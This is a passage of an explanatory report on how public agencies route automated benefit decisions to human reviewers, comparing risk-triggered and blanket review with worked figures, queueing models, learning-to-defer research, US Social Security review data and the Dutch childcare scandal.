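Lijo's formula can also be used to decide where to spend an additional hour. Selected cases are six times as likely to be wrong as the others, so the first minute spent on one finds six times as many errors on average. That advantage shrinks as the review goes on, because the reviewer has already found the easier errors. With a κ of 10 minutes, it disappears after about 18 minutes. An office would therefore correct the most errors by spending its first 600 or so reviewer hours on the selected cases and only then starting on the rest.

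Chohlas-Wood simulated paying for similar reviews in SNAP food assistance. From October 2027, states whose payment error rate is 6% or more must pay at least 5% of the benefits themselves. Many states are considering having an experienced worker check a caseworker's decision before payment, so the errors here are mostly human ones. Chohlas-Wood assumed that a reviewer spends 10 minutes on each part of a file and has a 50% chance of correcting the errors in it. When a risk score set the order of review, the error rate fell below 6% in 25 of the 27 states and districts that had started at or above that level. Review generally cost much less than the smallest penalty a state would otherwise face. A state in that position could sensibly pay for 22 hours of review per error, because it would avoid a penalty as well as correct a mistake.

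The simulation also included a language model that reads the file and flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a pay slip. Reviewing these flags first and then searching unflagged cases by risk brought 26 of the 27 below the threshold. Where both approaches succeeded, reviewing by risk score alone typically cost about seven times as much. Much of that advantage comes from assuming that a flag takes 5 minutes to check, 80% of flags are real errors, and reviewers correct 80% of those, so each correction takes about 8 minutes. Nobody has yet shown that a model can flag SNAP errors this reliably. The simulation also assumes that reviewers can miss an error but never create one, which makes every form of review look better than it would in the example office.

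Evidence from real reviewers comes from medicine. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish MASAI trial, in which software sorted breast scans by risk. One radiologist read the low-risk and intermediate-risk scans, and two read the high-risk ones. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to a single reader and the workload fell by 44.3%. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, which covers the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 with the usual two readers, and the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. The difference in cancers found could have been due to chance, but detection had not fallen. The trial supports concentrating reviewers' time on risky cases but not leaving the others unreviewed, since a radiologist read every scan. The software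 also gave the radiologists decision support, so the results can't be attributed to the sorting alone.

### When some errors do more harm than others

The calculation so far counts every error equally. To weight errors by harm, the office replaces the number of errors with the total harm they would do. The break-even rule is otherwise the same, so the risk-triggered gate is better if the cases it flags account for more than 40% of that harm.

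A trigger can capture most of the errors and still fail this test. Suppose the office built its trigger from past overpayments. The 180 errors it captures are mostly small sums that claimants can repay, while the 120 it misses include refusals that leave families without money for rent. If each captured error counts as one unit of harm and each missed error as h units, the risk-triggered gate prevents 135 units and the blanket gate prevents 30% of (180 + 120h), or 54 + 36h. The two are equal when h is 2.25, so if the missed errors are on average more than 2.25 times as harmful as the captured ones, the blanket gate prevents more harm, although it corrects fewer errors.

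Wrongful reversals change this result too. If each one does one unit of harm, the blanket gate does better than selective review only when h exceeds about 4.4. If reversing a correct decision in the unselected group does as much harm as missing an error there, the blanket gate never does better, because reviewers with 3 minutes per case correct 36 errors in that group and create 79. Exposure alone therefore doesn't justify a quick review of every case. In an office like this one, it would be better to add the high-exposure cases to the trigger and review them properly.

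Yu and colleagues turn this into a rule for single cases. A case should go to a reviewer if the probability of an error times its harm exceeds the cost of the review plus the expected harm from the reviewer's own mistakes. Their river example gives a missed dangerously warm day a weight of 100, a false alarm 3 and a review 1. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction of "safe" should go to a person when the chance of error exceeds 1%, and a prediction of "too warm" only when it exceeds 33%. The weights are illustrative, but the same reasoning explains why an office that considers a wrong refusal far worse than a wrong award would review nearly all refusals and few awards.

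Very low thresholds are hard to apply. Yu and colleagues compared a simple rule based on the software's own confidence with a model that combined six kinds of warning sign. The model was slightly better at ranking cases by their risk of error, but it sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31% for the simple rule, and cost more. It had to distinguish risks around 1% after learning from only about a hundred errors. An office with few confirmed errors on file would have the same problem.

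Harm can also be measured in staff time. In Lijo's model, checking is worthwhile once the error rate exceeds κ / (c − R), where c is the time needed to deal with a missed error and R is the time needed to fix one during review. With κ at 10 minutes, the unselected cases, which have an error rate of 1.5%, are worth at least a brief check if a missed error takes about 11 hours more to deal with than one caught in review. For the selected cases, the figure is just under 2 hours. An appeal could easily take 11 hours of officials' time. But the model leaves out wrongful reversals, so it overstates the value of checking.

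### How long people wait

A review of 15 minutes can delay a decision by much more than 15 minutes, because the case has to wait its turn. In the simplest queue, cases arrive at random, the length of reviews varies widely, and each reviewer works through a separate pile. The average wait before the review begins is

waiting time = average review time × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the reviewer's time in use. At 80%, the wait is 0.80 / 0.20 = 4 review times. At 95%, it is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. For reviews of 15 minutes, that means 1 hour or 4 hours and 45 minutes of working time. A manager who fills the last gaps in reviewers' schedules gets 19% more reviews done and makes people wait almost five times as long.

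Both of the example office's designs use all 500 hours. At 100% use, the formula has no finite answer, and in practice the backlog would keep growing. To bring use down to 80%, the office could raise capacity to 625 hours. It could instead shorten reviews to 12 minutes for selected cases, or 2.4 minutes under the blanket gate, and accept lower detection rates.

With 625 hours, the 10,000 applicants under the blanket gate wait an average of 12 minutes each. Under the risk-triggered gate, 2,000 applicants wait an hour each and the other 8,000 don't wait at all. The total wait is 2,000 hours either way, but the trigger concentrates it on fewer people, which matters if they include those who would be harmed most by a delay. Real waits last days because reviewers go home, handle other work and ask claimants for documents.

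Bartolucci and Vivo use a more general formula that multiplies the wait by a factor that depends on how much review times vary. The factor is 1 in the simple queue and one half if every review takes equally long. A few very long cases raise it. In one of their calculations, AI assistance cuts the average task from 60 to 51 minutes, but some errors are missed and later need long repairs. People then wait longer than they would without the AI, unless staff working by hand would be busy more than about 76% of the time. If the same staff handle corrections and appeals, an office should therefore include that work when it measures review time.

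A backlog can also make review less thorough. When the queue is long, each minute spent on one file delays everyone behind it, so in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, reviewers who weigh delay against errors check fewer files and spend less time on each. In one calculation, as risky cases become more common and the queue grows, the risk above which reviewers check a file rises from 11% to 33%, so they check less carefully when more is going wrong. These figures come from a model of sensible behaviour under pressure, not from observed staff, but an office that lets reviewers set their own threshold should expect it to rise as a backlog grows.

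### Research on handing cases to people

Computer scientists study the same choice under the name learning to defer. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) trace it to work by Chow in 1970, in which software declines to decide when its confidence is low. In 2018, Madras and colleagues objected that this ignores the official who receives the case and may find it just as hard. Learning to defer therefore hands over a case if the official is more likely than the software to be right.

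Taken literally, that rule would send every case to the best reviewer in the building. Alves and colleagues deal with this in a method called DeCCaF, which works in three steps:

1. One model estimates how likely the software is to be right about each case.
2. Another estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right, based on past decisions. It needs only one reviewer's decision per past case, which is what an office normally has.
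3. A solver assigns a whole batch of cases at once to minimise the cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on artificial data on bank account applications, with nine simulated fraud analysts. It cut the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average. It clearly beat the main rival method in five of six scenarios, but in the sixth it did no better than assigning cases at random. The gain is modest for an office that would have to model each employee's mistakes. The researchers also warn that the best analysts could receive the hardest cases and then look worse in their performance reviews.

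A fixed workload limit still ignores the current length of the queue. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study social media posts and send one to a reviewer only if the expected benefit outweighs the delay it causes for other posts. They estimate that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting, so the threshold for review rises when more of them are waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) likewise makes the penalty for a referral depend on how busy the experts are. This uses reviewers' time well but suits public administration poorly, because two claimants with identical files could be treated differently if one applied in a busy week. The office would have to defend that to the claimant who got no review.

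*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a method that accounts for reviewers getting tired. Earlier methods treat a reviewer as equally reliable all day. FALCON counts the cases a person has already handled and learns when to stop sending more. Its simulated reviewers improve briefly as they warm up and then decline. In image classification tests FALCON beat the other methods, and when simulated reviewers tired quickly it scored 71.7 on a combined measure of accuracy and workload, against 67.5 for the next-best method. Zhang and colleagues also gave simulated reviewers a fatigue pattern taken from real radiologists, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive scans.

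A reviewer in the example office would get through 100 cases in five hours at 3 minutes each, but would need more than three working days at 15 minutes each. This suggests that fatigue is a bigger problem for the blanket gate, though the comparison probably overstates the difference. FALCON treats every case as equally tiring, and 15 minutes with a medical file probably tires a reviewer more than 3 minutes with a form. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated software agents that need approval for their actions and found that sending 64% to 72% of actions to a reviewer let fewer dangerous ones through than sending all of them. However, the simulation used a fatigue curve that was assumed rather than measured.

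### Which numbers an agency must measure

An agency can replace most of the assumed numbers with its own. Each break-even value here comes from changing one number while holding the others fixed. It counts only corrected errors, except where wrongful reversals appear in the table.

| Quantity | Assumed value | Where the answer changes | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors the trigger captures | 60% | Below 40%, the blanket gate corrects more | Errors in selected and in unselected cases |
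| Detection rate at 3 minutes | 30% | Above 45%, the blanket gate corrects more | Share of known errors that reviewers find at normal speed |
| Detection rate at 15 minutes | 75% | Below 50%, the blanket gate corrects more | The same test with the longer review |
| Wrongful reversals | 1% of correct decisions | Above 0.9%, the 3-minute blanket gate creates more errors than it corrects | A second examination of overrides |
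| Harm of missed errors compared with captured ones | Equal | Above 2.25 times, the blanket gate prevents more harm, before wrongful reversals | Size, reversibility and effects of errors in both groups |
| Overall error rate | 3% | Doesn't change which gate corrects more; lower rates raise the cost per correction | Full examination of randomly chosen cases |
| Share of reviewer time in use | 100% | Delays rise steeply above about 80% | Arrivals and actual review times, including rework |

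The detection rates deserve the most effort to estimate, because the break-even point is one rate divided by the other and ordinary records don't contain either. An office knows how many errors its reviewers corrected but not how many they missed, so it has to test the reviewers on cases whose correct answers it already knows.

Better estimates also help an office decide what to spend money on. Raising the share of errors the trigger captures from 60% to 70% would let reviewers correct about 22 more errors a month, the same gain as spending another 500 hours on unselected cases. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) examines the trade-off between better prediction and more screening capacity, using long-term unemployment as its case study. It describes prediction as "a first and last-mile effort", which suggests that an agency with a middling trigger may gain more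 from hiring reviewers than from refining its model. Whether it does depends on what each improvement costs that agency.

The error rate needs measuring again after review begins, at least where staff prepare the decisions, because people may work differently once they know that someone will check. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) studied tennis umpires after cameras began to review their calls. For balls within 20 mm of the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points and the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1. The umpires' overall accuracy on balls within 100 mm didn't fall. Caseworkers who expect a reviewer to catch wrong refusals but not wrong awards might also start to make different mistakes, and a trigger based on their old mistakes would then flag the wrong cases.

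## Choosing what sends a case to a reviewer

An office can send a case to a reviewer because an error could do serious harm, because an error is likely, or for both reasons. The potential harm depends on the sum of money, whether the decision can be reversed, whether it goes against the person and how vulnerable that person is. If the office selects cases only on these grounds, reviewers spend much of their time on correct decisions. Signs that an error is likely include missing or conflicting data, a high predicted-error score and low stated confidence from the model. Selecting only on these signs may miss a rare error that causes someone to lose their home.

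### Triggers for exposure

The amount of money at stake is the easiest trigger to apply, because the figure is already in the file and an auditor can check whether the office followed the rule. That amount should be what an error would cost over time, which can be far more than the first payment. *Social Security Disability* (1994), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, puts the average disability insurance award in 1992 at about $79,000 in lifetime benefits, including health cover. In 2016, GAO recommended that the Social Security Administration give more weight to savings when it chooses which recipients to re-examine.

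Sending a case to a reviewer when the money involved exceeds a threshold protects public funds better than it protects claimants, because a small benefit may be most of what a household lives on. Staff also know the threshold and may keep cases below it.

Irreversibility is a better guide to harm, but the office has to judge it by what happens in practice. A benefits agency can correct a wrongful refusal and pay the arrears, but that won't restore a tenancy the claimant has lost in the meantime. Awards can be hard to reverse too. GAO found that SSA could generally stop disability benefits only by showing that the recipient's condition had improved, which is difficult if the person wasn't disabled in the first place. Since 1987, SSA had also carried out only about half of the more than 2 million re-examinations the law required, so many wrong awards were close to permanent. A reviewer can't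 work this out for each file, so the office should list in advance the types of decision it can't undo in practice.

A rule that sends every decision against the person to a reviewer needs no prediction, because the file already shows the proposed outcome. But it can send reviewers more cases than they have time for. If 2,500 of the example office's 10,000 decisions were refusals, reviewing each for 15 minutes would take 625 hours, more than the office has. A rule that covers only outright refusals also misses awards that are too low.

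Vulnerability is a reason for review because the same mistake does more damage to some people than to others. To use it as a trigger, the office has to know who is vulnerable, which often means recording sensitive information about health or domestic abuse. People who don't disclose such things get no extra protection. Review also delays decisions for the people most harmed by waiting. This trigger therefore makes more sense for refusals and cuts than for awards. If the office does hold back a vulnerable person's award, it can at least review that case first.

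### Triggers for likely errors

Missing or conflicting data is often the most useful sign of an error, because it also shows the reviewer where to look. A gap in the file matters only if filling it could change the result. According to GAO, SSA's quality reviewers returned a case with a missing document only if they thought the document might reverse the decision. In 1992 about 4% of the cases they checked had gaps that they judged harmless, but SSA had never tested whether those judgements were right.

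Some errors do not show up in the data. If a program applies last year's benefit rate to everyone, the files will be complete and consistent, but the benefit amounts will be wrong. Conflicts are also more common among people who have several employers, move often or spell their names in more than one way, so this trigger will select them more often even when they have made no mistake.

A predicted-error score comes from a statistical model that has learned which features tend to accompany wrong decisions. The score can combine many signs that are each too weak to justify a rule, such as a recent change of address and an unusual type of income. But the model can learn only from errors that somebody found. If reviewers habitually miss a certain mistake, the model will rate cases containing it as safe.

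How accurate the score must be depends on how the office uses it. If the office reviews a fixed number of cases, the score only has to rank riskier cases higher. If it reviews every case with at least a 10% chance of error, the percentages must also be right, so that about one in ten cases scored at 10% is wrong. The office can check this only if it examines some cases at every score level, including the low ones.

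### Sending cases to review when the model is unsure

*Beyond accuracy* shows that a model's stated confidence can be an unreliable trigger for review, though it is attractive because it comes with the answer and requires no record of past errors. The study tested eight configurations of GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on sorting 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, and compared the answers with human coders' labels. The configurations differed in such things as whether the instructions included examples or asked for reasoning first. A rule flagged an answer for review if its confidence score was below 0.99.

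The configurations were about equally accurate, at 68.2% to 70.3%, but the rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of their answers, depending on the configuration. An office that changed the wording of its instructions could therefore greatly reduce or increase its reviewers' workload with little change in the number of errors.

In the study's default configuration, the rule flagged 36.0% of the answers, and accuracy among the rest was 83.6%, compared with 69.6% overall. These figures imply that the flagged answers contained about 65% of all the errors. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the rule flagged only 0.9% of the answers and caught less than 2% of the errors. The model gave nearly all its answers a score close to 1, including the wrong ones.

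The way the study calculated the confidence score explains this failure. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the study used the highest probability for any valid topic code at one chosen position in the output. When the model reasons first, that position may come before the final answer, so the score may not measure confidence in the answer at all. A better way of extracting the score might have worked. An office that buys such a system could easily make the same mistake, because the software would still show a plausible number beside each case.

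The study covers one model and one task, and the human labels are judgements that could be wrong. Sorting parliamentary questions is very different from deciding benefit claims, so the percentages won't carry over. An office can still borrow the study's test by running the same past cases through every version of the system it might use, then comparing the share of cases flagged and the share of errors caught.

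An agency could use disagreement between several runs, instead of a confidence score, to choose cases for review. In the study, the eight configurations gave differing answers to 24.3% of the questions. Sending those to a reviewer would have caught about 48% of the default configuration's errors, about twice as many as a random sample of the same size. But on 191 questions, all eight configurations gave the same answer and the human coders gave a different one. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that a decision is right.

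### Hard rules first, then a score

No single trigger covers both exposure and likelihood well, so most offices will need several. The order in which they apply matters, and a workable one is:

1. Send every case that the law reserves for a person.
2. Apply a few hard rules for high exposure, such as any decision that ends a household's only income.
3. Score the remaining cases and send the riskiest ones until the planned review places are full.

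Hard rules come before risk scores because a low score shouldn't cancel a legal duty or outweigh a catastrophic loss. Severe errors are often rare, so a model has few examples to learn from. Rules are also easier than scores for claimants to understand and for courts to check.

The alternative is to rank cases by the probability of an error multiplied by its harm. This would make better use of reviewers' time if both numbers were reliable. But if the model were wrong about a dangerous case, that case could go unreviewed, whereas a hard rule would still send it to a reviewer.

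The example office's 2,000 selected cases could come about like this:

| Step | Cases selected | Wrong decisions among them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rules, applied to all 10,000 cases | 800 | 60 | 7.5% |
| Highest scores among the other 9,200 | 1,200 | 120 | 10% |
| Both together | 2,000 | 180 | 9% |

Each new hard rule leaves fewer review places for cases chosen by score. Suppose a manager proposes a rule that would add 400 cases, 12 of them wrong. To make room, the office would drop the 400 lowest-scoring cases it now reviews, 20 of them wrong. At a detection rate of 75%, reviewers would correct 9 errors among the new cases but miss 15 they would have corrected among the dropped ones. The rule is worth adding only if the errors it catches do, on average, more than about 1.7 times (15/9) as much harm as the errors it displaces. Without a calculation like this, an office is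 likely to add a rule after every scandal until hardly any places are left for cases chosen by score.

The office also has to choose between reviewing a fixed number of cases each week and reviewing every case past a fixed cut-off. A fixed number keeps the workload steady, but the office may review a file one week and not review an identical one the next. A fixed cut-off avoids this but requires spare staff for busy weeks. The office can set the cut-off using several months of past cases and revise it on announced dates.

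Routing can also have more than two outcomes. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) proposes four. Software completes the case under "auto" and "spot check", and waits for a person under "gate" and "hold". The level stays fixed once the system assigns it, so a later step can't remove the review. In a test on 11 appeals about approval for medical treatment, the system made no mistakes that would have taken effect without review, while two simpler designs each made five or six. Eleven cases are far too few to base a policy on, but locking the level is a sensible precaution in any system.

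### US Social Security: a hard rule, a quota and a score

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) has combined a fixed rule with targeted selection for decades. State agencies decide who counts as disabled for two federal programmes: disability insurance for people who have worked (Title II of the Social Security Act) and Supplemental Security Income (SSI) for people with little money (Title XVI). SSA must review at least half of the awards before they take effect, a procedure called pre-effectuation review. State examiners make the original decisions, so the evidence concerns human errors.

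In 1980 Congress told SSA to work up to reviewing 65% of favourable insurance decisions, and SSA picked the cases at random. GAO's *Social Security* (1990) urged Congress to let the agency focus on targeted reviews, which were more cost-effective. That year Congress cut the quota to 50% of awards and told SSA to review, where feasible, the awards most likely to be wrong. A 2005 law extended the reviews to adults on SSI.

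The system now selects cases automatically when the state agency enters its decision. According to SSA's *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* (2026), a predictive model draws a random sample from the decisions most likely to be incorrect. SSA's *Introduction to the Federal Quality Review* (2026) explains that a federal reviewer then examines the electronic file under the same policies as the state examiner. The reviewer lets the decision take effect if the file is in order, and otherwise corrects it or returns it to the state agency, which can contest the return.

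SSA's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* gives these results for fiscal 2024. The insurance column includes people who receive both benefits, and the last three rows are estimates.

| | Disability insurance | SSI only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards made | 519,615 | 171,558 | 691,173 |
| Awards reviewed | 265,611 (51.1%) | 88,885 (51.8%) | 354,496 (51.3%) |
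| Returned to the state | 11,656 (4.4% of reviews) | 2,960 (3.3%) | 14,616 (4.1%) |
| Changed to refusals | 4,652 (1.8% of reviews) | 1,055 (1.2%) | 5,707 (1.6%) |
| Still refusals after all appeals | 2,477 | 666 | 3,143 |
| Saved per dollar spent, including appeals | $14.0 | $3.3 | $12.5 |

The results were similar the year before, when SSA returned 4.3% of the awards it reviewed and changed 1.7%. It saved $13.2 per dollar on insurance and $4.2 per dollar on SSI.

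The review saves more than it costs because each wrong award is so expensive, even though more than 98% of the awards it holds back are upheld. It cost $74 million and permanently stopped about 3,200 wrong awards, including a few to existing recipients whose cases SSA reviewed. Stopping each wrong award cost about $23,000 and saved the government about $290,000 over the person's lifetime. A city that applied the same review to one-off grants of $5,000 would lose money.

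The savings don't measure how accurate the reviewers were. Reviewers turned 5,707 awards into refusals, and SSA expects about 45% of these to become awards again on appeal. Not all of those refusals were wrong, since an appeal can bring in new medical evidence or a condition can get worse. But if they all were, reviewers would have wrongly reversed about 0.7% of the correct awards they saw, close to the 1% assumed for the example office. The true figure could be higher, because some people who lose an award they deserve won't appeal. SSA counts the $14 million cost of the appeals, but not the months a disabled person spends without an income before winning one.

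#### What the quota costs

The law sets the same minimum for both programmes, although an insurance review saves over four times as much per dollar spent. Reviewers make lasting corrections only slightly more often in insurance reviews (0.9%) than in SSI reviews (0.7%). The main difference is the money at stake, which is about $355,000 for each lasting correction in insurance and $51,000 in SSI. Selecting cases by the money at stake would therefore shift reviews towards insurance, while selecting them only by the likelihood of error would shift far fewer.

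SSA spent $10 million on SSI reviews and saved $34 million. At the average return for insurance reviews, the same money would have saved about $140 million. That figure overstates what SSA could gain by moving the money, because the model rates most of the insurance awards not yet reviewed as safer. A fair comparison would use the return on the last few thousand reviews in each programme, not the average. Comparing returns also treats savings as the only aim. The quota does prevent a budget cut from quietly ending the reviews.

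A large quota also limits how much a good trigger can improve on random selection. If SSA picked half the awards at random, it would review about half the errors, and even a perfect trigger could only double that. In the example office, which reviews a fifth of its cases, a perfect trigger would find five times as many errors as chance. GAO's figures for 1992 fit this reasoning. That year SSA drew about 63% of the reviewed cases from error-prone categories and saved $186 million, but only $30 million came from the targeting. The unreviewed half of the initial insurance awards still contained about 1,790 wrong ones.

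For people who already receive insurance benefits, the law requires only enough reviews to ensure a high level of accuracy. In fiscal 2024, SSA reviewed 2.5% of the decisions to continue their benefits and changed 0.7% of those it reviewed. This flexible standard lets the agency focus on cases where errors are more common, but it also gives Congress a less specific requirement to enforce.

#### Does the model do better than chance?

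An agency can test a trigger by also reviewing randomly chosen cases and comparing the results. SSA randomly samples about 70 favourable and 70 unfavourable decisions from every state each quarter, according to its *Annual Data for Disability Determination Services (DDS) Accuracy*. SSA's *Annual Performance Report FY 2024* reports that the states' initial decisions were 97.8% accurate that year, so 2.2% counted as wrong. In the targeted review of initial awards, reviewers changed only 1.5%.

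This doesn't mean that the model is worse than chance, because the random figure includes refusals, which may be wrong more often than awards. SSA's *DDS Quality Performance Standards* (2024) also counts a faulty case as an error if the state fails to correct it in time, even when the decision might have stood. A proper comparison would need the error rate for randomly chosen awards alone.

GAO had that comparison for 1992. Reviewers returned 3.0% of initial insurance decisions in the random sample but only 2.2% in the pre-effectuation review. SSA officials attributed the difference to physicians having examined nearly all the random cases but only about a quarter of the others. GAO estimated that having physicians examine every case would have found about 1,700 more wrong awards and saved $84 million, at an extra cost of about $10 million. To learn how well its trigger works, an office must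 therefore review random and selected cases equally thoroughly. The 1992 figures also suggest that SSA could have gained more from additional physician review than from improving how it selected cases.

The current selection seems to find riskier cases. SSA reviewed 62.2% of awards made on reconsideration, after the state had first refused the claim, and changed 2.3%. It reviewed 50.0% of initial awards and changed 1.5%.

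#### Refusals

The quota applies only to favourable decisions. Congress had a financial reason for this, and appeals don't catch undeserved awards. But in 1992 SSA estimated that the states had wrongly refused about 55,600 people and wrongly awarded benefits to about 14,700. Between 1980 and 1993, awards generally became more accurate and refusals less accurate. GAO credits the review with part of the improvement in awards. Nobody has shown that it made refusals less accurate, although an examiner who knows that only awards face a mass review has a reason to refuse doubtful cases.

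SSA now checks some refusals before they take effect. The random sample includes them, and in a separate targeted review SSA uses a predictive model to pick out refusals likely to be wrong. SSA's *Annual Data for Disability Denial Reviews* describes the method, which resembles the one for awards. State agencies must correct the errors the targeted review finds, but these don't count against their accuracy ratings. SSA is required to review awards, which protects the budget, but the targeted review of refusals is voluntary, so claimants could lose that protection if money runs short.

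### When selection itself does harm

Critics of risk-triggered review object that people selected for review not only wait longer but may also have to produce documents or answer questions that feel like an accusation. If the trigger selects some groups more often than others, this burden is unequal even when every final decision is correct.

DWP now faces this objection. It is testing a machine-learning model to choose Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews. These can lead to a changed payment or a closed claim, so the model selects people for investigation rather than triggering human approval of a decision. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* cites the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, as saying that only 21% of the reviews find a payment error. The group fears needless stress for the other claimants, and says that earlier DWP tools disproportionately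 flagged older people, disabled people and non-UK claimants.

DWP replies that its staff will always make the decision and that the model only helps to choose cases. Its permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, said that the trial is subject to existing safeguards and equality standards and that the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. The department also credits the reviews with saving £1.7 billion. But the assurance about staff doesn't address the complaint about how cases are chosen, because even a caseworker who decides every claim fairly can't change how the model selected people, which sent one group to the interview twice as often.

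Whether 21% is low depends on how much a review burdens claimants. For each error that DWP finds, nearly four people go through a review of a correct claim. The ratio is far worse in the American disability review, where about 61 awards stand for each one that changes. But the American reviewers work from an electronic file, so most claimants probably notice only a delay. A trigger that leads to an intrusive investigation should meet a much higher standard than one that leads to ten minutes' reading.

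The 21% is also the share of reviews that find an error, not a measure of the new model's performance. If the model raised this share to 30%, DWP could find the same number of errors with 30% fewer reviews, and fewer people with correct claims would have to go through one. This is the best argument for the trial, and DWP could support it by publishing the share for each group of claimants. DWP says it has to keep some of the model's criteria confidential so that people can't exploit them, but it could publish these results without revealing how the model works.

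The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how much damage selection can do. In the 2010s, the tax authority picked applications for manual checks with a risk model that used nationality as one indicator. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications but couldn't see why they had scored high. The data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The model was only part of the scandal. The tax authority also wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, and strict recovery rules could force a family to repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Manual checks did not protect these families, because the officials who were supposed to correct the model treated a high score as grounds for suspicion.

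#### How past reviews can bias a score

Removing nationality from the data doesn't guarantee a fair score, because the record of past errors may already be biased. Suppose 1,000 of the example office's cases come from one district and 9,000 from elsewhere, and 3% are wrong in both groups. In the past, staff checked 40% of the cases from the district and 20% of the others, at random within each group, and found every error in the cases they checked. Their records would then show 12 errors for the district and 54 for the rest:

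- district: 1,000 × 3% × 40% = 12 recorded errors, or 1.2% of its cases
- elsewhere: 9,000 × 3% × 20% = 54 recorded errors, or 0.6% of the cases

A model that treats unchecked cases as correct will learn that the district is twice as risky. The office will then check the district more and find more errors there, which will seem to confirm the model. Training only on checked cases would solve the problem here, because the error rate among them is 3% in both groups. Real offices rarely choose cases at random, so they need to include some randomly selected ones in the training data.

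A group can also have a higher error rate for reasons unrelated to honesty. SSA reviewed 72.1% of awards to people who qualified for both disability insurance and SSI, and changed 2.2%. For people who qualified for insurance alone, it reviewed 44.4% of awards and changed 1.5%. People who qualify for both are poorer, so poorer claimants are more likely to wait for a review. The higher error rate gives SSA a reason to review these cases more often, but the claimants are then waiting because of errors that state examiners make.

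The fairness problem is reversed for refusals, because a review before the refusal takes effect gives the claimant another chance, and the group that the trigger selects less often loses out. An office should therefore calculate selection rates separately for proposed awards and proposed refusals. If a trigger selected 30% of one group's awards and 10% of its refusals, with those rates swapped for everyone else, the combined rates could look equal.

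## What reviewers do when every case reaches them

Having a person review every automated decision avoids the unfairness of choosing whose cases to check. How much this protects people depends on what the reviewer does with each file. A reviewer who sees thousands of mostly correct proposals has good reasons to stop reading them closely.

### How a review becomes a rubber stamp

Habit is the most obvious cause. In the example office 3% of decisions are wrong, so a reviewer at the blanket gate sees about 32 correct proposals for every wrong one. A reviewer who skims those 32 gets the same results faster than one who reads every page, and learns that skimming is safe. Errors are also unevenly spaced, and about one in five runs of 50 cases contains none. Under the risk-triggered gate there are about 10 correct proposals for every wrong one, so careful reading finds an error more often.

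Time pressure strengthens the habit. Approving may take one click, while disagreeing means finding the evidence, working out the right answer and often explaining it to someone. A reviewer with 3 minutes per case who spends 15 on a doubtful file falls four cases behind, and can catch up only by approving other files faster.

People are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before they form their own, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper on supervising AI. Psychologists call this anchoring. A reviewer who has just read "refuse, income too high" will tend to look for the income that explains the refusal, and may not check whether the payslips cover the right month.

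Disagreeing with the software is also personally riskier for reviewers than agreeing, because they can blame it if they approve a wrong proposal but not if they reject a correct one. Some offices make disagreeing harder still by requiring staff to justify an override in writing or ask a supervisor for permission, while approvals require neither.

These pressures produce automation bias, the tendency to defer to a system and examine the case less thoroughly. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe two kinds of mistake that result. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, such as an underpayment that triggered no warning. They make errors of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, for example by signing a refusal when a payslip in the file shows that the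 claimant qualifies.

### When agreement is justified

Frequent agreement with the software doesn't prove that a reviewer is rubber-stamping. If the software is right in 97% of cases, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of its proposals. A hurried reviewer with 3 minutes per case approves about 98%, under the detection and wrongful reversal rates assumed for the example office. A reviewer who rejects 3% of cases at random also approves 97%, but corrects only 9 of the 300 errors and reverses 291 correct decisions.

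Override rates alone are a poor test of an approval gate because they don't show whether the reviewer would have noticed a wrong proposal.

Regulators sometimes fail to make this distinction clearly. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* describes European and British guidance that treats decisions as automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. An office that took this literally might press its reviewers to disagree more, and they could easily comply by overturning correct decisions.

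People can also rely on a system too little. After seeing an algorithm make mistakes, some ignore it even when it is more accurate than they are, which researchers call algorithm aversion. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most studies of automation bias concern questions a person could in principle answer, such as whether an aircraft has a fault. Studies of aversion mostly concern predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Checking whether a claimant's income is below a limit is closer to finding a fault, so over-reliance may be the bigger danger in a benefits office.

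### Green's review of human-oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policy documents: 23 laws and bills, 8 pieces of official guidance, and 10 documents about disputed risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by the kind of human role they rely on.

| What the policy relies on | Documents | Green's objection |
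|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions taken "solely" by software | 20 | An agency can escape the limits by adding a person in name only |
| Human discretion to depart from the software | 14 | People tend to depart from it in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No document defines it precisely, and its usual elements don't reliably improve decisions |

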